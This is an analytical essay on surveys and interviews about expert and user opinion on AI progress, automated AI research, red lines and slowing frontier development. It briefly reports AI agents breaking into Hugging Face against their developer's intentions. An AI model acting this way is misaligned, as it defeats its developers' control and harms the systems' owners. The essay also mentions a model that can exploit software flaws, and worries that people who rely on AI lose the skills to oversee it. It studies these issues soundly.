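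The two surveys also differ in scope. Grace's team asked about "global AI progress", which includes systems that read medical scans or predict the weather, while the 2026 survey asked about frontier development, a small part of that progress. A researcher who wants better medical AI soon, but more caution with the most powerful general-purpose models, might have answered "current speed" in 2023 and supported a frontier slowdown in 2026.

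The weight this majority deserves depends on who ran the survey, whom they invited, how many people replied and which answers they could choose from. A poll of people who attend AI safety workshops could easily find a majority for slowing down even if most of the profession opposed it. Without those details, the result is a good reason to check whether opinion has changed, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

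### Whether opinion has moved since 2023

Ordinary differences in survey method can raise the share of respondents who choose "slower" from about a third to about half. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, 27% chose the current speed. Without that option, 47% would have chosen "slower", assuming those respondents split between "slower" and "faster" in the same proportions as everyone else.

Non-response bias could have an even larger effect. If 35% of the profession wants slower progress, as in 2023, but those researchers are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about slowing AI, about 52% of the replies would favour a slowdown. That result would support the headline "more than half" even though nobody had changed their mind.

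The meaning of "slower" also depends on how fast AI is moving at the time. A researcher in 2023 might have thought that AI was advancing about as fast as society could handle, and answered "current speed". If AI advances twice as fast in 2026, she would answer "slower" even though her opinion about what society can handle is the same. Even in 2023, 60% of Grace's respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, compared with 17% who said it had been faster in the first half. Such a shift in answers would still matter to a government, since more researchers would be unhappy with the actual pace, but it would be a reaction to faster progress rather than a new view of the technology.

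There are reasons to expect some real change in opinion. By late 2026, AI systems could do much more than in 2023, and agents had broken into Hugging Face against their developer's intentions. But dramatic events have not always made researchers more cautious. ChatGPT's release and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey. The share of respondents who wanted safety research to have a higher priority had risen from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but it rose only to 70% in 2023. The average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

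The American public is now much more united on the speed of AI development than researchers were in 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. The same share of Grace's respondents were content with the speed, but the rest were almost evenly split. The poll can't substitute for a new survey of researchers, who have been far more positive than the public about AI's benefits. It also measured opinions of the present speed, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to restrain it.

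Researchers' support for slowing AI has probably grown since 2023, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The best test would be to put the 2023 question, with the same five answer options, to a new sample of authors from the same six conferences and journals. A second question about frontier AI alone would show how much the narrower wording changes the answers.

### How an "if others do too" condition could change the answer

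The 34.7% who chose a slower pace in 2023 were imagining that everyone slowed down together. Support for slowing down alone is probably lower. Suppose that 35 of every 100 researchers want slower progress if all projects slow equally, but 15 of those 35 would object if their own country slowed while others carried on. Support would then be 35% in a survey with Grace's wording but only 20% in one that asked about a slowdown by the researchers' own country alone.

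Fear of rivals is a common reason for objecting to a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A researcher who agreed with him could still have chosen "slower" in Grace's survey. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own.

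The London statement about developing AI "as quickly as possible" had no such condition. Some of the researchers who agreed with it may prefer that everyone go slower but want their own side to go fast as long as the race continues. Others may want the benefits of AI as soon as possible. The survey counts these two groups together, although an international agreement could win over the first and would probably not satisfy the second.

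A question without the condition would also miss a view held by some company leaders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The paper also recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies, although it predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority.

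Asking researchers what they would do themselves would measure the effect more directly. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers at frontier AI companies would stop work only if enough others did the same, and it includes plans for a survey. Its provisional list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A survey could test whether Western researchers would still take part if the pledge left out the Chinese companies, by describing the pledge with those companies to half of the respondents and without them to the other half. If far fewer people in the second group were willing to sign, competition with China would be a major reason for their reluctance. If the two groups gave similar answers, researchers who refused would probably have other reasons, such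 as doubts about the danger or unwillingness to give up their jobs.

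## Interviews with researchers at AI companies and universities

Surveys reach few people who work at frontier AI companies. Of the 227 members of Saeri and colleagues' risk panel who gave their type of employer, nine worked at one. An interviewer can also ask people why they believe something and what would change their minds. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research for his study with Douglas and Krueger. Twenty named it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would arrive, whether progress would then run out of control, and whether governments should set red lines.

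### How Field and colleagues ran the interviews

The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. The sample included eleven current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. At the end of each conversation, Field asked for the names of other researchers who might see things differently or had thought deeply about the subject. This method, known as snowball sampling, helps an outsider reach employees of secretive companies, but it tends to favour people who know one another. The team tried to offset this by seeking out contrarians.

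Field worked from 14 core questions and added follow-ups. He first asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the interviewee had read *AI 2027* (a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people), and whether to expect an intelligence explosion. He then asked what companies would do with such systems, and then about the risks. The interviewees had discussed automated AI research for most of the conversation before he asked how it compared with other dangers from AI, which probably made them more likely to rank it highly. Researchers who found the subject silly may also have declined the invitation. The result of 20 out of 25 is therefore not an estimate of the share of all AI researchers who hold this view.

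After the interviews, Field sorted what people had said into themes. He devised the themes alone, so he could not compare his judgements with a second reader's. An AI model did part of the sorting. For one question, its instructions were to extract exact quotations and give each interviewee a number, such as 1 for expecting companies to keep their best systems internal or 3 for expecting public release. The counts of themes show only how many people raised a subject. If six people mentioned a danger, some of the other nineteen may have feared it too.

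### Why automated AI research worried them

In 18 of the 25 transcripts, interviewees described automated AI research as a risk that amplifies the others. A system that does AI research well could simultaneously improve AI's ability to write software, design molecules and hack into computers, so each existing danger would grow sooner. In 17 transcripts, Field found that interviewees feared institutions would lag behind. For example, a regulator might need two years to write a rule about a certain kind of system, while companies replaced that kind every few months.

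Other worries came up less often. Six people thought that the first company or country to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close. Six feared that people would lose their jobs or their importance, and a professor in China pointed out that this included AI researchers. Three thought that commercial pressure would push companies to use such systems before they were safe.

Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, and 16 expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion, usually because of technical limits. At least 11 must therefore have done both. These views are consistent, since faster research can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

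### Disagreement about the obstacles

Field's essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (August 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI systems could match the work of human AI researchers. Most of the company researchers took this view, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough would have to come first.

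Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and the main disagreement was about whether AI could come up with them. A PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea before it succeeds. Developers can train an AI system to write code because they can check automatically whether the code works, but they have no such check for whether a hypothesis is promising. A professor who disagreed saw much of AI research as a search through an enormous number of possible settings, which a machine with enough computing power could do. He saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

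The two disagreed less about the near future. The same PhD student expected an AI system to make a real contribution to training methods within a year or two. So a researcher can expect AI to do a lot of useful research soon and still doubt that it will produce the next fundamental advance.

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) found a similar spread of opinion among eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. All eight thought engineering work, such as coding and debugging, would drive the automation. They disagreed mainly about when AI would be good enough at it. They named unreliability, weak planning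 and a lack of novelty among the remaining problems.

Owen also showed the researchers sample tasks, such as changing part of a model's design and testing the result. Six of the eight thought that an AI system able to do such tasks by itself would automate a substantial fraction of their hours, and one put the figure at 60%. If AI did 60% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

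The optimists in Owen's study look closer to the truth two years later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses code-running agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". It also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### How much faster automated research might go

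*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews that Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked the researchers what would happen after full automation. The researchers were to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

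The table gives some of their estimates. The last column divides the normal time by the time needed in the scenario.

| Researcher | Normal time for the progress | Time with automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | About 4 months | 10 times |
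| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

None of the researchers expected progress to speed up anywhere near 900-fold. Most thought that experiments would limit the speedup, because a test that needs a month on thousands of chips still takes a month, however quickly someone thought of it. AI systems could partly get around this limit by choosing better experiments, avoiding mistakes and testing more ideas at small scale, although some methods work only in large models.

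The five researchers, from leading companies, disagreed about whether progress would keep accelerating over a longer period. Researcher 4 expected most of the gain early on, while Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and thought they mostly represented people who expect fast progress. They also told the researchers to assume full automation, so the estimates don't show how likely it is.

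### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

In July 2025, a month before Field's interviews began, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on the same subject for people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off below human ability in at least some important areas.

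Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. If an AI system writes excellent code but struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects a plateau may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress may blame poor software tools and predict that better ones will soon fix the problem. Similarly, a rise in the share of research tasks that AI can do might mean that full automation is near, or only that AI has finished the easy tasks and is about to reach the hard ones.

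Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. The workshop's participants nevertheless broadly agreed that one was possible and that preparations should begin now.

### How each side explains the other

Researchers at frontier AI companies told Field that their experience had made them take automated AI research seriously. One said that the arguments people had raised in earlier years "just turned out to be false". Others said that their companies' leaders raised the subject themselves and encouraged staff to discuss it. In a later NPR piece, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that his concern came from seeing first-hand how quickly the systems were improving.

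Academics described a very different environment. One professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where a person who doesn't criticise an idea may seem not to understand it. The field also has a long history of broken promises. Another interviewee said a researcher who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a third thought an academic could lose funding for it. If these accounts are right, some university researchers may be more worried than they admit to colleagues, and others may never have considered the risks carefully.

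Interviewees also said that AI companies tend to attract people who already believe AI will soon transform the world, in addition to offering high salaries and large research budgets. If most employees held this belief before they joined, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is true. But employees can believe AI will be powerful without believing it will be safe. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has conducted off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that some worried employees stay because they think rivals would build the same systems without them.

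The sceptics' remaining explanation was money, since frontier AI companies depend on investors, who may pay more for a company that seems close to automating research. This is a good reason to doubt press releases, but an anonymous interviewee has less to gain from exaggerating. Toner and colleagues also heard in private conversations that heavy use of AI inside the companies was "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". That supports the companies' account of what their tools do now, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are right or that people closer to the technology are better judges of its risks.

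The divide between companies and universities has exceptions, such as the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Interviewees familiar with China reported widespread scepticism there, and the professor in China said the country's AI companies focused on useful products. Several Europeans gave similar accounts of their own colleagues. Part of the difference may therefore be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, but 25 interviews are too few to separate the effect of where people live from that of who employs them.

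### Whether the strongest systems will stay inside companies

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Field reports in his essay that, of the 20 people who stated a clear expectation, ten thought companies would keep their most capable models internal, four expected full public release, and six expected a mixture. The 17 must therefore include some who thought the public would still get a weaker version. A company could make one by distillation, which is training a smaller and cheaper model to imitate a larger one.

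A company normally earns money from a model by selling access to it. But once a model speeds up the company's own research, selling access also helps competitors, so the company may do better by keeping the model to itself. However, some interviewees thought that companies would still need revenue and would lack the specialist knowledge to use their systems in every other industry. A few doubted that secrets would last long, because employees change jobs and rivals often make the same discoveries.

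If the majority is right, outsiders will know less about the most dangerous systems when those systems are improving fastest. This would especially affect university researchers, whose expectations could diverge further from those of company researchers.

### Objections to red lines

The interviewees were split over red lines for automated AI research, and even those who favoured them saw difficulties.

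One difficulty with red lines is deciding exactly where to draw them. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a government could forbid any AI system that completes a 40-hour programming task in a standard test. Officials could check this easily, but a system might pass the test and be harmless, or fail it and still be able to improve itself. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to the actual fear, but people would disagree about when a system had reached that point.

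Verification is even harder. A researcher at a frontier AI company said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Ordinary programming tools already make software more efficient automatically, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from routine work. Some interviewees feared that effective enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance or an authoritarian government.

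The third objection was that governments could draw the line too early and block useful research, or too late for it to have any effect. One company researcher thought that AI might automate AI research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have delayed progress for nothing.

A former employee of a frontier AI company gave the best argument for red lines, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule cannot take account of circumstances, but this also makes it harder for a company under pressure to argue its way past the rule. The objections are strongest against a permanent ban with a single numerical threshold. They are weaker against a line that triggers only a temporary halt and an outside review, because a mistake would then delay work by months rather than block the technology permanently.

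### Support for transparency

Almost all the interviewees thought companies should tell governments or the public more about what their systems can do. They suggested that companies report how far they have automated their own research and disclose more about the models they use only internally. Five clearly preferred such transparency measures to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. One of them wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that governments could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

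This support for transparency may be widespread but not strong. Field asked his interviewees detailed questions about red lines and a possible treaty, but did not raise the objections to transparency. The workshop participants discussed transparency at greater length and also generally favoured it, but they disagreed about whether it should be compulsory and whether companies should report to the public or only to government agencies. Some participants with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally. Toner and colleagues explain that a legal duty could lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to disclose, and that the required measurements could soon be out of date.

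Transparency also postpones the problem of specification. Suppose a company reports that AI systems designed half of its experiments last year, up from a tenth the year before. A government would still have to decide whether to act, and the two camps at the workshop would probably interpret the figure differently. But the government would have information that only the company has now. Without the report, a change of that size would be hard to notice from outside.

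### What has changed since the interviews

All of these interviews took place before the events of 2026. Companies now say publicly what their researchers told Field in private. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors by themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Some milestones the interviewees proposed have become less useful. They often cited METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a person. One company researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and reach 40 hours after five more doublings, which implies the spring of 2027. By August 2026, Field reported that the trend was becoming hard to measure because it is difficult to assemble enough test tasks that take people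 several days.

Academics' views may be moving towards those of researchers at AI companies. Field reports that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. In November, the academic computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea had long been abstract but the abilities of current AI now made it seem plausible. One workshop and one professor's view are too little evidence to tell how many academics have changed their minds.

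More recent interview research has mostly addressed other questions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for example, combines interviews with a survey to examine what research on people can contribute to AI safety and ethics. Field wants the US government to run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. If the researchers were asked the same questions every year, officials could see whether their expectations were changing and compare their private views with their employers' public statements.

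## What people who use frontier AI in their work say about it

Most skilled people who regularly use frontier AI find it useful, and many also fear for their careers. Few bring up a catastrophe unprompted, and none of the large studies of such users reports asking whether AI development should slow down. Usefulness, fear for one's job and fear of catastrophe need separate evidence, because a programmer may save hours a day with AI and expect to lose her job to it without ever having thought about human extinction.

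### Young mathematicians

In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. That autumn, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, the three had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department, to support a letter about the problems AI was causing, but it spread to other universities.

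*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports on a survey that asked young mathematicians whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had gone down and 9% said it had gone up. The question didn't measure how far the probability fell, so a student who went from 95% sure to 90% would have given the same answer as one who went from 80% to 10%. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so.

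Many of these mathematicians use AI heavily and dislike it. Among those who described their use, 85% had used AI to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes, 54% to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs. Of those who rated the experience, 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. According to DeepTech, more than 60% of users paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind colleagues who publish faster with AI, so it is poor evidence that the mathematicians welcome AI.

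Respondents' fears were mainly about work. About 76% expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and 7% expected it to make one easier to get. One respondent compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 for a professor's AI use. Nearly 70% worried that money for basic mathematics would go to private AI companies instead.

Some of the unhappiness would remain even if the jobs were safe. About 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", which means turning machine-made proofs into explanations that others can learn from. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field if that were the only work left. This may seem surprising, because they ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for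 choosing mathematics. Several doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion, or that people would do it for long before AI took it over.

The survey was voluntary, and its authors do not present the sample as representative. Students who were upset about AI had the strongest reason to fill in a questionnaire that began as a complaint to a department. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and all of them answered before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. A repeat survey today could easily show more pessimism.

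### Established mathematicians and the speed of AI results

Mathematicians with secure posts describe AI more warmly. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes, "For me personally, at this stage in my career, AI is a fantastic tool." He has used it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams, but he also wants mathematicians to protect what AI might otherwise irreversibly destroy. A statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics got help from GPT-5.5 with a proof that might have taken him a week alone. He could imagine a satisfying career of teaching without research, and was uneasy mainly about the future of his students and postdocs.

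Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many were optimistic about AI's impact, which surprised the journalist. These conversations are no more representative than the MIT survey, but they suggest that the whole profession may not share the pessimism found in that survey.

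The clearest complaint about speed came on 11 September 2026, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve important open problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they object that AI companies treat such problems as tests of their models, while mathematicians value them for the ideas that people discover while solving them. Companies have announced some results too hastily to explain the new methods or credit earlier work. Producing "true or false" verdicts ever faster might destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow.

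Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and expects them to interpret AI's proofs together in the same way. He has a stake in the question because his employer builds such systems, but that doesn't affect his historical examples.

The declaration is about how AI companies behave in one field, so the 7,000 signatures do not count as support for slowing frontier AI.

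### Programmers

Programmers have used AI at work for longer than people in most other professions. The 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries (Stack Overflow, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, and the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 70% to 60%.

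ADTmag (2026) reports that 66% of respondents had trouble with AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Three-quarters said that even if AI could do most coding tasks, they would still turn to a person when they didn't trust its answer.

Programmers now rely on AI much more. In the 2025 survey, about 31% used AI agents at least once a month. By April 2026, 40% of developers in a smaller Stack Overflow survey, reposted by traeai, used them every day. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that in a separate survey of 7,258 web developers, the average share of code written by AI rose from 28% to 56% in a year. Respondents to such surveys are not a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and that the 2026 round is hard to compare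 with earlier ones because it worded the question about AI use differently.

People can distrust AI's accuracy without fearing AI. A programmer who regularly fixes its mistakes may feel fairly sure that it won't take her job or escape human control. If the tools improve, she may become less frustrated but more worried about both risks.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) provides some direct evidence about job fears from interviews with users of the company's Claude models. Software engineers worried more about losing their own jobs than primary school teachers did. One engineer was "pretty much 24/7 concerned". Across all occupations, people in the quarter of jobs whose tasks Claude performs most often were three times as likely to raise this worry as people in the quarter whose tasks it performs least often.

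### Anthropic's engineers and researchers

Anthropic's technical staff are both insiders and expert users. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and were 50% more productive with it, up from 20%. About 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building small tools or running extra experiments.

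Even so, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull or easy to check, and kept most design decisions for themselves.

Some worried about losing the skills they no longer practised. Engineers learn how the surrounding system works when they track down a difficult fault by hand, and they miss much of this if Claude goes straight to the answer. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work takes the same skills that relying on Claude may erode. One employee worried more about "the oversight and supervision problem" than about being unable to do the work alone. Others were content to let old skills fade, and one said they could recover them if necessary.

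Loss of skill could also increase capability risk, since people who can't follow what an AI system has done are less likely to notice when it does something dangerous. But the employees were talking about their daily work, and Anthropic reports no answers about catastrophe or the pace of AI development.

Many were unsure what would happen to their careers. One felt optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Another described coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

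The productivity figures are less reliable than the descriptions of how the work has changed. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the employee's name, so respondents may have hesitated to criticise their employer's product. About half of them answered a general post on the company's messaging system, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. An earlier METR study also found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up. The number of code changes each engineer completed per day did rise by 67% when Anthropic introduced its coding tool, which supports the claim of higher output, though more changes do not always mean more useful work. The models these employees used are now far behind the best available.

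### Claude users in general

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people in 159 countries who took part. Many of them are not expert users, but the study is much larger than any other of its kind. Claude sorted the answers into categories.

About 81% of interviewees said that AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped it would do for them. Interviewees raised an average of 2.3 concerns when asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to their hopes or values. The most common were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Malicious use, which includes hacking and biological weapons, came up in 13% of interviews. Existential risk came up in 6.7%, or about 5,400 interviews, which is fewer than the 11.7% in which people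 complained that AI was too restricted.

Neither the 6.7% nor the London survey's 3.4% is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The question also directed people's attention to their own hopes, so someone who had just said she wanted AI to help her leave work on time would naturally think next of errors that might keep her late.

Anthropic also counted how many people mentioned each of five benefits and five matching harms, and noted whether they had seen the benefit or harm first-hand or only expected it.

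| Benefit and matching harm | Mentioned benefit | Had seen it | Mentioned harm | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning / losing the habit of thinking | 33% | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions / unreliable answers | 22% | 19% | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support / dependence | 16% | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time / being no better off | 50% | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| Earning more / losing work | 28% | 19% | 18% | 4% |

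Most people who mentioned a benefit had experienced it. Fear of losing work was mostly about the future, since 18% mentioned it but only 4% had seen it happen.

Interviewees who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to mention the matching harm, though most of them did not. According to Anthropic, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. About 16% of all interviewees mentioned the benefit, 12% the harm, and 22% at least one of the two, so about 6% must have mentioned both, compared with about 2% if the two were unrelated. The link was weakest for money and jobs, where an estimated 8% mentioned both, compared with 5% expected by chance. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion than these figures support, that hope and fear usually exist within one person rather than in opposing camps, much as among the ambivalent AI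 scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey.

Part of the link may come from the interview itself. Claude asked about hopes first and then about developments that would conflict with them, which encourages people to name the downsides of what they have just praised. Anthropic replies that this would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the link varied from 1.6 to 3 times the chance level. Differences in talkativeness may also inflate the link, because someone who speaks for an hour will mention more benefits and more harms than someone who gives one-line answers.

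Anthropic surveyed the American public with a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% said they worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Claude users answered an open question instead, and 22% mentioned jobs and the economy. Because the question formats differed, the gap doesn't show that users worry less than other people.

A structured survey gives a better idea of how many users expect to lose their own jobs. Anthropic (2026) analysed answers from about 9,700 Claude users, roughly 30% of them in computing and mathematical occupations. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38% of those (about 4% of the whole sample) gave AI as a reason. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third saw a more than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job.

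### Whether heavier users worry more

Anthropic's studies of Claude users seem to conflict on which users worry most about their jobs. For its 2026 survey, the company linked people's answers to records of how they used Claude and calculated how often each person handed over a whole task with little further input. Those who did this most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job over the next year. They also expected better effects on the meaning of their work, their autonomy and their contact with other people. In the interviews, however, people whose work had sped up the most were more likely than those with smaller gains to see their jobs as under threat. People whom AI had slowed down were also unusually worried. Some were artists and writers who found AI little help in their own work but feared it would take their customers.

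The two results measure different things. A translator who gives Claude a few whole documents a week delegates nearly everything but uses it little, while a programmer who works through every problem with it step by step uses it all day but delegates less. A person can also expect AI to raise her pay next year and still fear that it will eventually replace her. The survey is stronger evidence than the interviews because respondents answered direct questions about their prospects. In the interviews, Claude inferred both the speed-up and the worry from what people happened to say.

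Occupation could explain some of the pattern in the interviews. Software developers reported some of the largest productivity gains, and AI already does many of the tasks in their field. They might be just as worried if they had never used it themselves.

Neither study can separate the effect of using AI on people's views from differences in who chooses to use it. For example, a group of 100 programmers might include 50 who are worried about AI and 50 who are not. If 20 of the worried programmers and 40 of the others became regular users, and nobody's opinion changed, a survey would find that 33% of users were worried, compared with 75% of non-users.

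Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may be more willing to delegate. It tried to adjust for this using how long each person had used Claude, assuming that early adopters are more enthusiastic, and the results hardly changed. But length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Some people start early out of alarm or because their employer tells them to, and people who disliked Claude and stopped using it are missing from the data.

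The same problem affects evidence about trust. In a Stack Overflow survey (2026), 47% of weekly users said that distrust of AI's results was a barrier to learning with it, compared with 38% of daily users. Experience may build trust, or distrustful people may use AI less often.

A better test would use a large employer that introduces AI to its departments one at a time, in random order. Researchers could survey all the staff before the first department starts and again before the last one does. If worry grew more among people who already had the tools than among those still waiting, using AI would be the likely cause. The researchers could also ask about catastrophe and repeat the question Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the best pace of progress, to learn whether people who come to depend on AI want it to advance faster or more slowly.

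## Why people who benefit from AI may still want it to advance more slowly

A programmer who relies on AI every day can hope the next model arrives later without contradicting herself, because a delay would not take away the model she already has. If that model saves her ten hours a week and the next one would save her twelve, a year's delay means she would save two fewer hours a week during that year. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans for AI, includes a temporary pause as one option. During the pause, companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, so her service might even improve.

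Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

The benefits of a new model go mainly to the people who sell or use it, but a catastrophe would also harm people who never used AI. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model six months early, with a 0.1% chance of an accident that costs the world $100 trillion. The average cost to the world is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its average loss is only $1 billion. The company therefore gains on average by releasing early, even though the world as a whole loses unless customers gain at least another $90 billion.

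Many of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Without that skill, the model would be safer but worse at protecting software. Alexander (2026) warns in *Introducing Plan A* that someone could also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon.

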